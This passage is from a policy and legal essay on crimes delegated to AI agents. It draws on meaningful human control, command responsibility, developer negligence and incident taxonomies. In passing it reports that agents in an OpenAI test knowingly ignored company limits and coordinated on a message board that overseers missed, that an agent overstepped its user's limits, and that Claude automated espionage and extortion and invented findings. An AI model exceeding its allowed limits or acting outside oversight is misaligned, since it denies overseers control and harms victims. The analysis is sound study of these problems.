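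A common objection to "meaningful human control" is that the term is too vague. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that people were using it without specifying whether they meant control over the weapon system, its critical functions or individual attacks. The same ambiguity arises with agents. An extortionist who can shut down his agent at any moment controls the system, but if he never learns whom it is attacking, he doesn't control the individual attacks. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which sets no fixed minimum.

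Some vagueness is probably unavoidable. Negligence law relies on "reasonable care", which is just as vague, but courts have had many cases in which to work out what it means, whereas they have had almost none about autonomous weapons.

In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark warns against defending a weapon on the grounds that it isn't "fully autonomous". Handing over more functions can reduce human control to an unacceptable level well before the machine performs all of them. This is also a good reason to ask which of the six decisions in an operation a user handed over, not just whether the agent was autonomous.

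### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. By December 2025 their expert group had a provisional draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control" but calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Among other things, the draft would have states:

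- limit the types of targets, and the duration, area and number of attacks
- have a human assess whether the use of the weapon is lawful
- ensure that the system can't significantly change its mission without human intervention
- be able to deactivate the system in time, or build in a way for it to disable itself
- train operators, and reduce automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a computer's output too readily

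Under the draft, a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person set the parameters for its targets. By that reasoning, the extortion campaign of summer 2025 involved autonomous targeting, even though the user had written the scheme for ranking victims. The provision about changing the mission describes what went wrong in the attack on Hugging Face.

In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia had first removed several clauses in a closed session, including one on human review of AI-identified targets. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) also reports that wording on human control had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN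 Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari sees a problem with how the September text describes an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts required the parts of the weapon to be "functionally integrated", he explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), but the new text requires only that they operate together. In a military network, the sensor that finds a target and the software that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to determine in advance what the weapon consists of. An extortion campaign run by an orchestrator, its subagents and whatever outside services they find raises the same difficulty, and it is hard to require control over a system whose boundaries are unknown.

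The treaty's review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to start negotiations. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision. It ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

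*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this happened. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 on the last morning the proposal had also lost its reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the wording of the outcome supports his account. Anyone who wants to apply the standard to AI agents therefore can't take a definition from a treaty.

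### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control more precisely. They proposed two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing, and adapted both from a theory of when people control their own actions.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If a commander has good reason to spare hospitals, a weapon he uses should hold its fire when a target turns out to be a hospital. The weapon can meet this condition without understanding the reason.

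The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each action, and such approval doesn't guarantee that either is met. The officer watching the ship's gun could meet both without approving anything. Someone who approves every strike but doesn't know how the system picks its targets fails the tracing condition.

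OpenAI's test did badly on both the tracking and tracing conditions. Many of the agents knowingly ignored the company's limits, so they weren't tracking its reasons. Its leaders missed the significance of the agents' message board, so it is doubtful that anyone understood the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

The tracking condition is hard to check in advance because an agent that stays within a limit in a thousand simulated cases may still exceed it in a real one.

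### Is a person who approves in control?

Human control can become a formality if the human only approves what the machine proposes. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the report is accurate, humans authorized the strikes but often exercised little judgment about them.

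The approval points in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, where operators took minutes to review hours of Claude's work, may look similar. Whether the operators had real control also matters legally, because a California law covers certain conduct by AI systems that has "no meaningful human oversight".

The operators probably had meaningful control over individual attacks. They had chosen each target, they could stop Claude before it broke in, and they knew from experience that it invented findings. The tracing condition is also easy to meet, because they had built software to direct an AI system against foreign organizations and so understood what it could do and that others would blame them for what it did. They had less control over what to steal, since they could hardly check hours of Claude's sorting in the time they spent on it.

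But none of this helped the victims. The operators checked Claude's work to make sure the spying succeeded, and every false finding they caught made the campaign more effective. A careful human reviewer in war might protect civilians by noticing that a target is a school, but in an espionage campaign, careful review helps the attackers by catching problems such as a stolen password that doesn't work.

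### Command responsibility

Military law has long dealt with people who set goals and leave others to carry them out. A general can't watch every soldier, but he can be guilty of war crimes he didn't order. Coco describes this rule, known as command or superior responsibility, as holding superiors responsible for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime.

The best-known early case involved Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops killed large numbers of civilians in the Philippines in 1945. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control them, although prosecutors had not shown that he ordered the killings. Critics have argued ever since that he had lost contact with many of his troops and couldn't have stopped them.

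The statute of the International Criminal Court is more demanding. A military commander is responsible if:

- he had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces that committed the crime
- he knew about the crime or should have known, given the circumstances
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it to the authorities
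- the crime resulted from his failure to control his forces properly

The rule for commanders is attractive as a model for AI agents because it covers what a commander "should have known". If an extortionist's agent attacked a hospital against his instructions, prosecutors would have to prove that he knew of the risk to convict him of the most serious computer charges. Under a similar rule, it might be enough to prove that he ran the agent for weeks and never looked at what it was doing.

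The rule would be hard to apply to AI agents, however. It requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and an AI agent can't commit one, so legislators would have to write a new offense. The test is also more lenient for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. An extortionist using an AI agent would be a civilian, and a law modeled on this test wouldn't hold them liable if they never checked what the agent was doing.

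The most difficult requirement is effective control. International courts interpret it as the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, so someone who starts an agent that he can't stop may not have it. In 2018 appeals judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. They did so partly because they thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander. A rule that excused people for being remote would benefit criminals who set up agents to run without them.

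Command responsibility seems a better fit for the managers of an AI company. Like officers, they have lawful authority over something dangerous, which is a good reason to require them to supervise it. US law already has a civilian version for a few kinds of business. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. He had left the cleaning to subordinates, but he had the authority to make sure they did it. The offense was minor and required no intent, and he was only fined. Applying the same approach to a break-in by an AI agent would require a new law.

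### When the controller is the criminal

The expert group's draft calls for human judgment and control to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law, so the human is supposed to be the safeguard. In a delegated crime, people need protection from the human who directs the agent, and the measures that protect them from a lawful user's agent can help a criminal.

| Measure | Lawful user | Extortionist |
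|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets | Keep the agent out of other people's systems | Direct it to victims who can pay |
| Limits on time and number | Contain the damage from a mistake | Help him avoid attention |
| Approval of each attack | Gives him a chance to refuse | He approves |
| Ability to switch the agent off | Stops an agent that misbehaves | Lets him stop when the police get close |

The difference from war is only partial, because some commanders want to kill civilians, and meaningful control over their weapons wouldn't stop them. Campaigners never claimed the standard would, and they leave such killings to the laws on war crimes. But most armies at least accept that the law applies to them, so they have people who can carry out a requirement of human control, whereas an extortionist has already rejected the law that the standard is meant to enforce.

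Tracking has the same weakness. An agent that picks the victims its user would have picked, spares those he wants to spare, and stops when he has enough money responds perfectly to his reasons. The user also understands what the agent does and knows that others will blame him. If only his reasons count, the campaign is under meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that greed isn't a relevant moral reason. In a 2020 paper on self-driving cars, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argued that the reasons a system should respond to can come from designers, lawmakers and society as well as the driver. On that view, an agent that helps with extortion fails the tracking condition because it ignores the victim's interests and the law. This seems right as a judgment on the agent, but it stretches the idea of control. If an agent is under human control only when it does what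 society has good reason to want, the standard requires agents to behave well but no longer identifies a person in charge.

If people are guiltier for what they control, criminals also have an incentive to control less. A criminal is guilty of the extortion either way, but the incentive applies to harms beyond his plan, such as the patient's death after the attack on the hospital. If he never reads the logs, he can say he had no idea that his agent ignores limits, whereas reading them might give him knowledge that would help to prove recklessness.

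The law has dealt with a similar excuse from people who give up control of themselves. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), the House of Lords held that someone who got drunk voluntarily couldn't use drunkenness as a defense to a charge of assault, because getting drunk was itself reckless. Courts or legislators could apply the same reasoning to a criminal who chooses not to supervise his agent. The rule should probably cover only people who start with a criminal goal, since most lawful users will leave agents unsupervised for good reasons.

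So far there is no sign that criminals are giving up control to reduce their guilt. They also have practical reasons to keep it, as the operator behind JadePuffer seems to have found after the first attack.

### Whose control should the standard require?

When the user's goal is lawful, he should have meaningful control over the agent, and the developer should make that possible. The user usually knows better than the developer what he wants and which systems he has permission to use. Requiring his approval before the agent accesses anyone else's systems would be a sensible minimum.

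When the user is a criminal, the developer has to keep control. It can train the model to refuse extortion, and it can watch for signs of extortion and cut off the user's access. Under the two conditions, the model should respond to the developer's reasons for refusing even when the user has reasons to go on, and someone at the company should understand what the model can do and accept responsibility for releasing it. The developer doesn't know in advance which users are criminals, so it has to keep this control over every user's agent.

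This is weaker control than Article 36 had in mind. A developer can't review individual attacks that a criminal has split into harmless-looking tasks. Closer monitoring would leave everyone else with less privacy and give a few companies a great deal of power over what other people's agents may do. They could use that power to stop a journalist's agent as well as an extortionist's.

The developer's control doesn't reduce the user's guilt. Asking what the developer controlled helps to establish who else could have prevented the harm.

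With a model that criminals can download, the last moment at which the developer had any control was when it decided to release it.

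## What does the developer owe the victims?

A developer probably owes some care to the people its customers could harm, and more once it has signs that a particular customer is committing crimes. No court seems to have decided whether a developer must compensate the victims when a user delegates a crime to an AI agent, but a growing number of chatbot lawsuits raise much the same issue.

The extortionist owes his victims compensation too, but they often can't find him, or he has already spent the money. A developer is easy to find and can usually pay. A lawsuit is also easier to win than a prosecution, because the victim only has to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, and most claims don't require proof that anyone at the company intended a crime.

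### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is the usual claim against someone who caused harm through carelessness. If the extorted accounting firm sued the developer, it would have to prove four things:

- The developer had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming people like the firm.
- It breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable developer would have done.
- The breach caused the harm.
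- The harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

Duty is hard to establish because courts don't generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, though they make exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

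A company that helped create the danger may owe a duty even without any special relationship. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money in an investment scam sued Meta because its AI tools had allegedly written parts of the scammers' advertisements. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge let the negligence claim proceed in March 2026 because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle". The developer of an extortion agent would find it even harder to present itself as a bystander. If the model runs on the developer's servers, those servers send every command the model chooses during the campaign.

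Whether the developer breached its duty depends partly on how burdensome a precaution would have been. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $1 million check would remove a 10% chance of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million, so skipping the check would be careless. The burden includes burdens on other people, such as security testers whom the check blocks by mistake. Courts rarely have exact numbers, but they weigh the same factors.

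The developer could argue that it didn't cause the harm, because the extortionist would have used a downloaded model instead. This is plausible if the extortionist is an expert, but less convincing for someone like the ShinyHunters affiliates, who often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from.

Even a firm that proved all of this could lose, because negligence law usually doesn't compensate purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak emptied the surrounding neighborhood. A $50,000 ransom is a financial loss, and courts haven't settled whether encrypted files count as damaged property. The rule has exceptions, and it doesn't apply to deaths, so it wouldn't block a claim by the family of a patient who died after an attack on a hospital.

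### When the user's crime breaks the chain

If someone else commits a crime between a careless act and the harm, the careless party may not be liable. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), intruders set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland, and the fire damaged neighboring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner wasn't liable, largely because it had no reason to expect a fire.

A third party's crime usually doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole jewelry. The decorator had to pay because the reason to lock the door was to keep thieves out. American courts apply a similar rule.

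Developers train models to refuse extortion because some customers will try to use them for it. A developer that carelessly left out this training could hardly argue that the extortionist's crime broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the victim's loss. That argument would be stronger if nobody had reason to expect the crime, but Anthropic has published detailed accounts of extortion by AI agents since August 2025.

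The agent's own choices probably don't break the chain of causation either, since courts are likely to treat the agent as the user's tool. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a new California law under which a company that developed, modified or used an AI system generally can't escape civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

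A closer comparison may be negligent entrustment, which makes people liable for handing something dangerous to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a very drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother asked a Missouri gun shop not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one anyway, and she killed her father. The state's supreme court let the mother's claim go ahead.

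A developer knows almost nothing about most of its customers, so at first it is like a gun shop selling to a stranger. Once its monitoring flags an account for extortion, it is more like the shop that had taken the mother's call. Unlike the shop, the developer keeps control of a hosted agent and can withdraw it after the first victim, before there is a second. It can't withdraw a downloadable model, just as the shop couldn't take back the gun, and it releases the model to everyone at once without ever seeing the customers.

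A negligence claim is simpler when there is no criminal between the developer and the victim. Mondaq suggests negligence may fit the Hugging Face attack better than computer crime law, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters and the attack harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

### Do the rulings on platforms and guns protect developers?

The US Supreme Court has rejected two prominent attempts to make companies pay for crimes by people who used their services or products.

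*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Istanbul. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the attack, because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack, as Mayer Brown (2023) explains, and found that the allegations didn't show it. The companies had hardly screened their users, but according to Akerman, the relatives hadn't identified any duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service illegally.

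In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused seven American gun manufacturers of helping dealers who sold to traffickers. Under the opinion (FindLaw), a party aids a crime only if it takes an active step toward the crime and wants it to succeed. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports that Mexico had complained about lawful practices across the industry without identifying the dealers who broke the law. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer isn't an accomplice to every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law", as quoted in *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

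These rulings would probably defeat a claim that a developer aided and abetted delegated extortion, because an agent's break-in doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted one. But neither ruling decided what ordinary negligence requires. Mexico had to prove more than negligence because a federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, and AI developers have no equivalent protection. In June 2026, in *Cisco v. Doe*, the U.S. Supreme Court also limited suits against a technology supplier over abuses abroad, but it did so under a 1789 statute on violations of international law, because it held that Congress should decide whether to create such claims.

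Some of the reasoning in *Taamneh* also doesn't fit a product that carries out the crime. The Court saw the platforms as largely passive because they treated the Islamic State like any other user, and people planned and carried out the killings. An agent that breaks into a firm, copies its files and writes the ransom note carries out most of the crime itself. It would be odd to call this the developer's failure to intervene.

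The New York ruling in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) is a better precedent for developers because it concerned negligence. The state's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because a gun could be sold several times before reaching the shooter and the maker had little control over those sales. The ruling could protect a company that releases a downloadable model, but it is much less help to one that runs the model for the criminal.

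### Is an agent's crime someone else's content?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so people usually can't sue Facebook over another user's post. In a companion case to *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court declined to define the scope of this protection.

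The law seems a poor defense for an agent's break-in, because stealing files isn't publishing information. The ransom note is closer to publishing, but the model usually writes it. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that the scammers were responsible for the advertisements. The judge accepted that Meta's AI tools wouldn't have written the text without the scammers' prompts, but concluded that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the scammers' own advertisements.

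By this reasoning, the protection depends partly on how much the user delegated. If an extortionist dictates the note and the agent sends it, the words are his, but if he types only "extort money from businesses", the model writes them. But *Bouck* is a weak precedent. The judge dismissed the case in June because the claims belonged under federal securities law, so a higher court is unlikely to review his ruling on Section 230.

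Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, said at a February 2026 event that the law shouldn't shield AI companies from liability for content they generate, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The legal scholar Jess Miers warned at the same event that a blanket exclusion for AI could also remove protection when AI only sorts or edits other people's material. That concern is reasonable for search tools but has little to do with an agent that extorts someone.

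Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many suits over conversational AI now avoid Section 230 by focusing on a system's design or a company's lack of care. Courts have let several of these claims proceed without discussing the statute.

### Lawsuits over harm by chatbot users

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to psychological harm, injury or death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Many concern harm to the users themselves. In the cases closest to delegated crime, a user harmed or threatened someone else.

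The largest group of these lawsuits follows a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. An 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one complaint. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

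*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April and that 30 people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that others in the company overruled it. OpenAI disputes this and denies that public relations influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police. The first seven complaints include claims for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability, according to Edelson (2026), the law firm that brought them. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases, according to its motion, which is quoted in *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026).

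The Tumbler Ridge cases could show what a developer must do after it recognizes a dangerous user. Unlike the Missouri gun shop, OpenAI cut off the user's access, so the main issue is whether it also had to warn someone and keep the user from coming back. A duty to keep users from coming back would matter in extortion cases too, because an extortionist whose account is closed can easily open another.

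A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying ChatGPT helped her former partner stalk her. Her lawyers at Edelson say OpenAI's safety system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account. OpenAI said it suspended the account as soon as it learned of her situation, a day before she sued. In an emergency order, a California judge told the company to hand over his chat logs and keep the account locked until a hearing in May, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. The order did not find that OpenAI had been negligent.

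Other suits are also at an early stage:

- The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut in August 2025, sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. It alleges that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and directed them at her (Fortune (2025)). In April 2026 a federal judge let a related suit on behalf of the son's estate proceed, but only decided that it didn't have to wait for the state case (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).
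- Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 after his son's suicide. He alleges that the chatbot Gemini had sent his son on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien (2026)).
- OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow has rejected its free speech defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).
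- Another suit alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

No reported ruling in these cases decides whether a developer owes a duty to its users' victims. The most useful decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims over the suicide of her son, who had used the companies' chatbot (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). The judge held that the companies plausibly owed a duty because the risks of a humanlike chatbot were foreseeable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court won't rule on the decision.

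In all of these cases, the chatbot allegedly influenced or advised a person, who still had to act. The victims must therefore prove how the conversations affected that person's state of mind. A victim of an agent would not have this difficulty, because they could use the log to identify the commands that caused the damage. A free speech defense would also be weaker, because breaking into a server isn't speech.

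*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent's own actions. Amazon sued the maker of an AI browser that logged in to customers' accounts and shopped for them with their permission. Despite that permission, a judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims under computer access laws, largely because the browser allegedly kept going after Amazon had told the company to stop. The judge's order is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird points out that the judge focused on the company's conduct rather than on whether a person had directed each login. But unlike a developer whose agent breaks into an accounting firm, Perplexity wanted its browser to enter Amazon's site.

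### Is a criminal's agent a defective product?

In much of the United States, product liability law makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and bystanders can sue as well as customers. For design defects, though, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Courts also have not settled whether software is a product. The judge in *Garcia* treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

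Riedl and Desai distinguish an "errant tool", which does something its user didn't want, from a "bad tool", which helps a malicious user do what they wanted. Product liability law handles errant tools more easily than bad ones. An agent that extorted a firm after being told to earn $100,000 lawfully looks defective in much the same way as a car that accelerates by itself.

The agent's own choices are weaker evidence of a defect when the user asked for extortion. Picking a vulnerable firm and setting a ransom it can afford are signs that the agent works well. The possible defect is that the agent didn't refuse, as the developer designed it to do. That failure resembles a blade guard coming off a saw. But a determined user can remove a blade guard, and the manufacturer isn't automatically liable when he does. The victim would have to show that a better safeguard was feasible. If the agent then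 attacks a hospital that the user had told it to avoid, the hospital could point to a second defect, unrelated to the user's criminal purpose.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive answers part of this question. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove fault. If the technology is too complex for them to prove a defect, a court can presume one once they show it is likely. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes a victim because someone else's act contributed to the damage, which helps victims of criminal misuse.

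Even so, the accounting firm couldn't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and data loss. It doesn't cover ransom payments, or property or data used only for professional purposes. A hospital patient could claim for an injury.

The patient would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the directive's preamble, manufacturers must foresee some misuse, such as a worker's lapse of concentration or a child's behavior, but deliberate extortion is very different from these. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption will cover some downloadable models, but probably not those a company releases as part of its business.

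### What reasonable care required

Suppose the user tells a hosted agent to "extort money from businesses", without a cover story, and the agent agrees. The accounting firm is its first victim, and several more firms follow.

The firm has a good argument that the developer was careless. The request was plainly criminal, and refusing such requests would have hardly affected lawful users. Complete delegation strengthens the victims' case against the developer in one respect, because the user has to tell the agent what he wants. If he had planned the campaign himself and divided it into ordinary programming tasks, the developer might have seen no sign of a crime.

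If the user says the work is an authorized security test, the developer may have acted reasonably in letting the agent start but carelessly in letting it send a ransom note, which no such test requires.

A single failure doesn't prove carelessness. Jailbreaks sometimes defeat good training, and even the better monitors miss some campaigns. Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a company has implemented reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. Similarly, in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had worked hard to reduce false statements and had warned users about them. Statutes that require developers to publish safety frameworks may help courts decide which safeguards are reasonable.

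After a monitor flags the ransom note, the developer has much less of an excuse. It should stop the agent, close the account, look for other accounts belonging to the same person and try to warn the firm. Anthropic notified affected organizations after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If the developer does nothing and the agent extorts a second firm the next day, the second firm has a much better claim against the developer than the first.

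The developer might say that no employee had read the alert. The judge in *Bouck* rejected a similar argument about automated advertising checks, writing that Meta couldn't claim ignorance just because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". Goldman criticizes him for not examining closely enough when a machine's detection counts as a company's knowledge. Millions of weak alerts shouldn't all count. But a developer that receives a clear alert and has no process for reading it has probably been careless, even if the alert doesn't count as knowledge.

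There are good reasons to limit what developers owe victims. Defenders need the same skills as extortionists, as Hugging Face found when commercial models' filters blocked its investigation. Making developers liable for every crime committed with their models would encourage them to block even more defensive work, which would leave some victims worse off.

Liability could also discourage developers from looking for abuse or publishing what they find, since every report makes the next crime more foreseeable. In *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib says that frontier AI companies have no duty to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face attack, so the public depends heavily on voluntary disclosure. Courts could limit this effect by judging developers mainly on how they respond to warnings and by treating a failure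 to look for abuse as careless in itself, so that companies gain nothing from knowing less.

The developer of a downloadable model has to take reasonable care before release. It can test how useful the model would be to an extortionist and how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and it can decide not to publish the model. If courts required care only from companies that can intervene during a crime, they would place the greatest burden on developers that already have some control over how criminals use their models. Some extortionists would switch to downloaded models, and their victims would have a much harder time finding anyone to sue.

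## How are such incidents classified and reported?

The best-known public database of AI incidents records the cause of each incident in a single field, and when a criminal uses an agent, the entry is normally "human". The data therefore don't distinguish a crime that the user directed step by step from one for which the user supplied only the goal. Reporting laws cover so few events that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

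### The MIT causal taxonomy

The coding scheme comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collected risks that researchers, companies and governments had described in published frameworks and sorted them by cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) introduced the current version, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of these risks, 1,480 had enough detail to code.

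| Field | What it records | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome is expected when someone or something pursues a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Whether the risk occurs before or after deployment | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

Among the risks that people have written about, the most common combination of actor, intent and timing is a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, at 18%. An AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment is second, at 14%. These two categories roughly match the old division between misuse and accidents. The percentages are shares of the risks written about, so they don't show how often humans or AI actually cause harm.

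A delegated crime could go under "other" in the entity field, which in the paper covers risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI. But "other" also covers risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified, so a crime whose division of labor is known in detail would be grouped with them. The shorter definition in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* doesn't mention interaction. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that sorting causes into human and AI is a simplification.

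### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects public reports of harm involving AI. Each record names the alleged developer of the system, whoever allegedly deployed it and those it harmed. These fields distinguish the company that built a system from a criminal who used it, but no field records which decisions the system made.

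The AI Incident Database also attaches classifications from outside groups. Its *List of taxonomies* includes the MIT scheme, one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that describes harms, and one that describes technical failures. A language model applies the MIT scheme, and it coded both of the 2025 campaigns as human, intentional and after deployment. Those codes do not reflect how much Claude reportedly did itself. *Incident 1263*, the database's record of the espionage campaign, describes Claude as automating 80 to 90% of the intrusions, and a news story attached to the extortion record describes Claude deciding what to steal and how much to demand.

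The AI Incident Database has no separate record for the extortion campaign. Its *Incident 1201* combines the campaign with a North Korean scheme to get remote jobs and with the sale of AI-written ransomware, because Anthropic had described all three in the same report, and one set of codes covers them all. The model classified the extortion under cyberattacks but the espionage under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", so someone counting AI cyberattacks by category would miss the espionage campaign.

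The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a reporting framework that can record more of this information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory question is how the AI system is related to the incident, and the person reporting can choose one or more of six answers. Three of the answers are that the system caused the incident, that it contributed to the incident, and that it missed a problem it was supposed to catch. The other three are that people misused the system or relied on it too much, that people made mistakes with it, and that the system worked as intended but broke the law.

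Being able to choose several answers helps, but the definitions fit delegated crime poorly. An AI system is a direct cause if it malfunctions or produces an erroneous output, and an agent that extorts a firm efficiently has done neither. It is a contributing factor if its role was secondary, which is hard to say of an agent that did nearly all the work. That leaves the category that covers both intentional misuse and overreliance, so an extortionist would get the same code as a doctor who trusts a computer's wrong diagnosis.

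Two of the optional questions are more useful. One is whether someone used the system wrongfully, and the other is what the system's highest level of autonomy was, from supporting a human to acting with no human in the loop. Together, the answers could distinguish an unattended extortion campaign from one in which a person approved every attack. But the autonomy scale, like Feng and colleagues', measures supervision, so an agent that followed a criminal's detailed plan unsupervised would still get the highest level.

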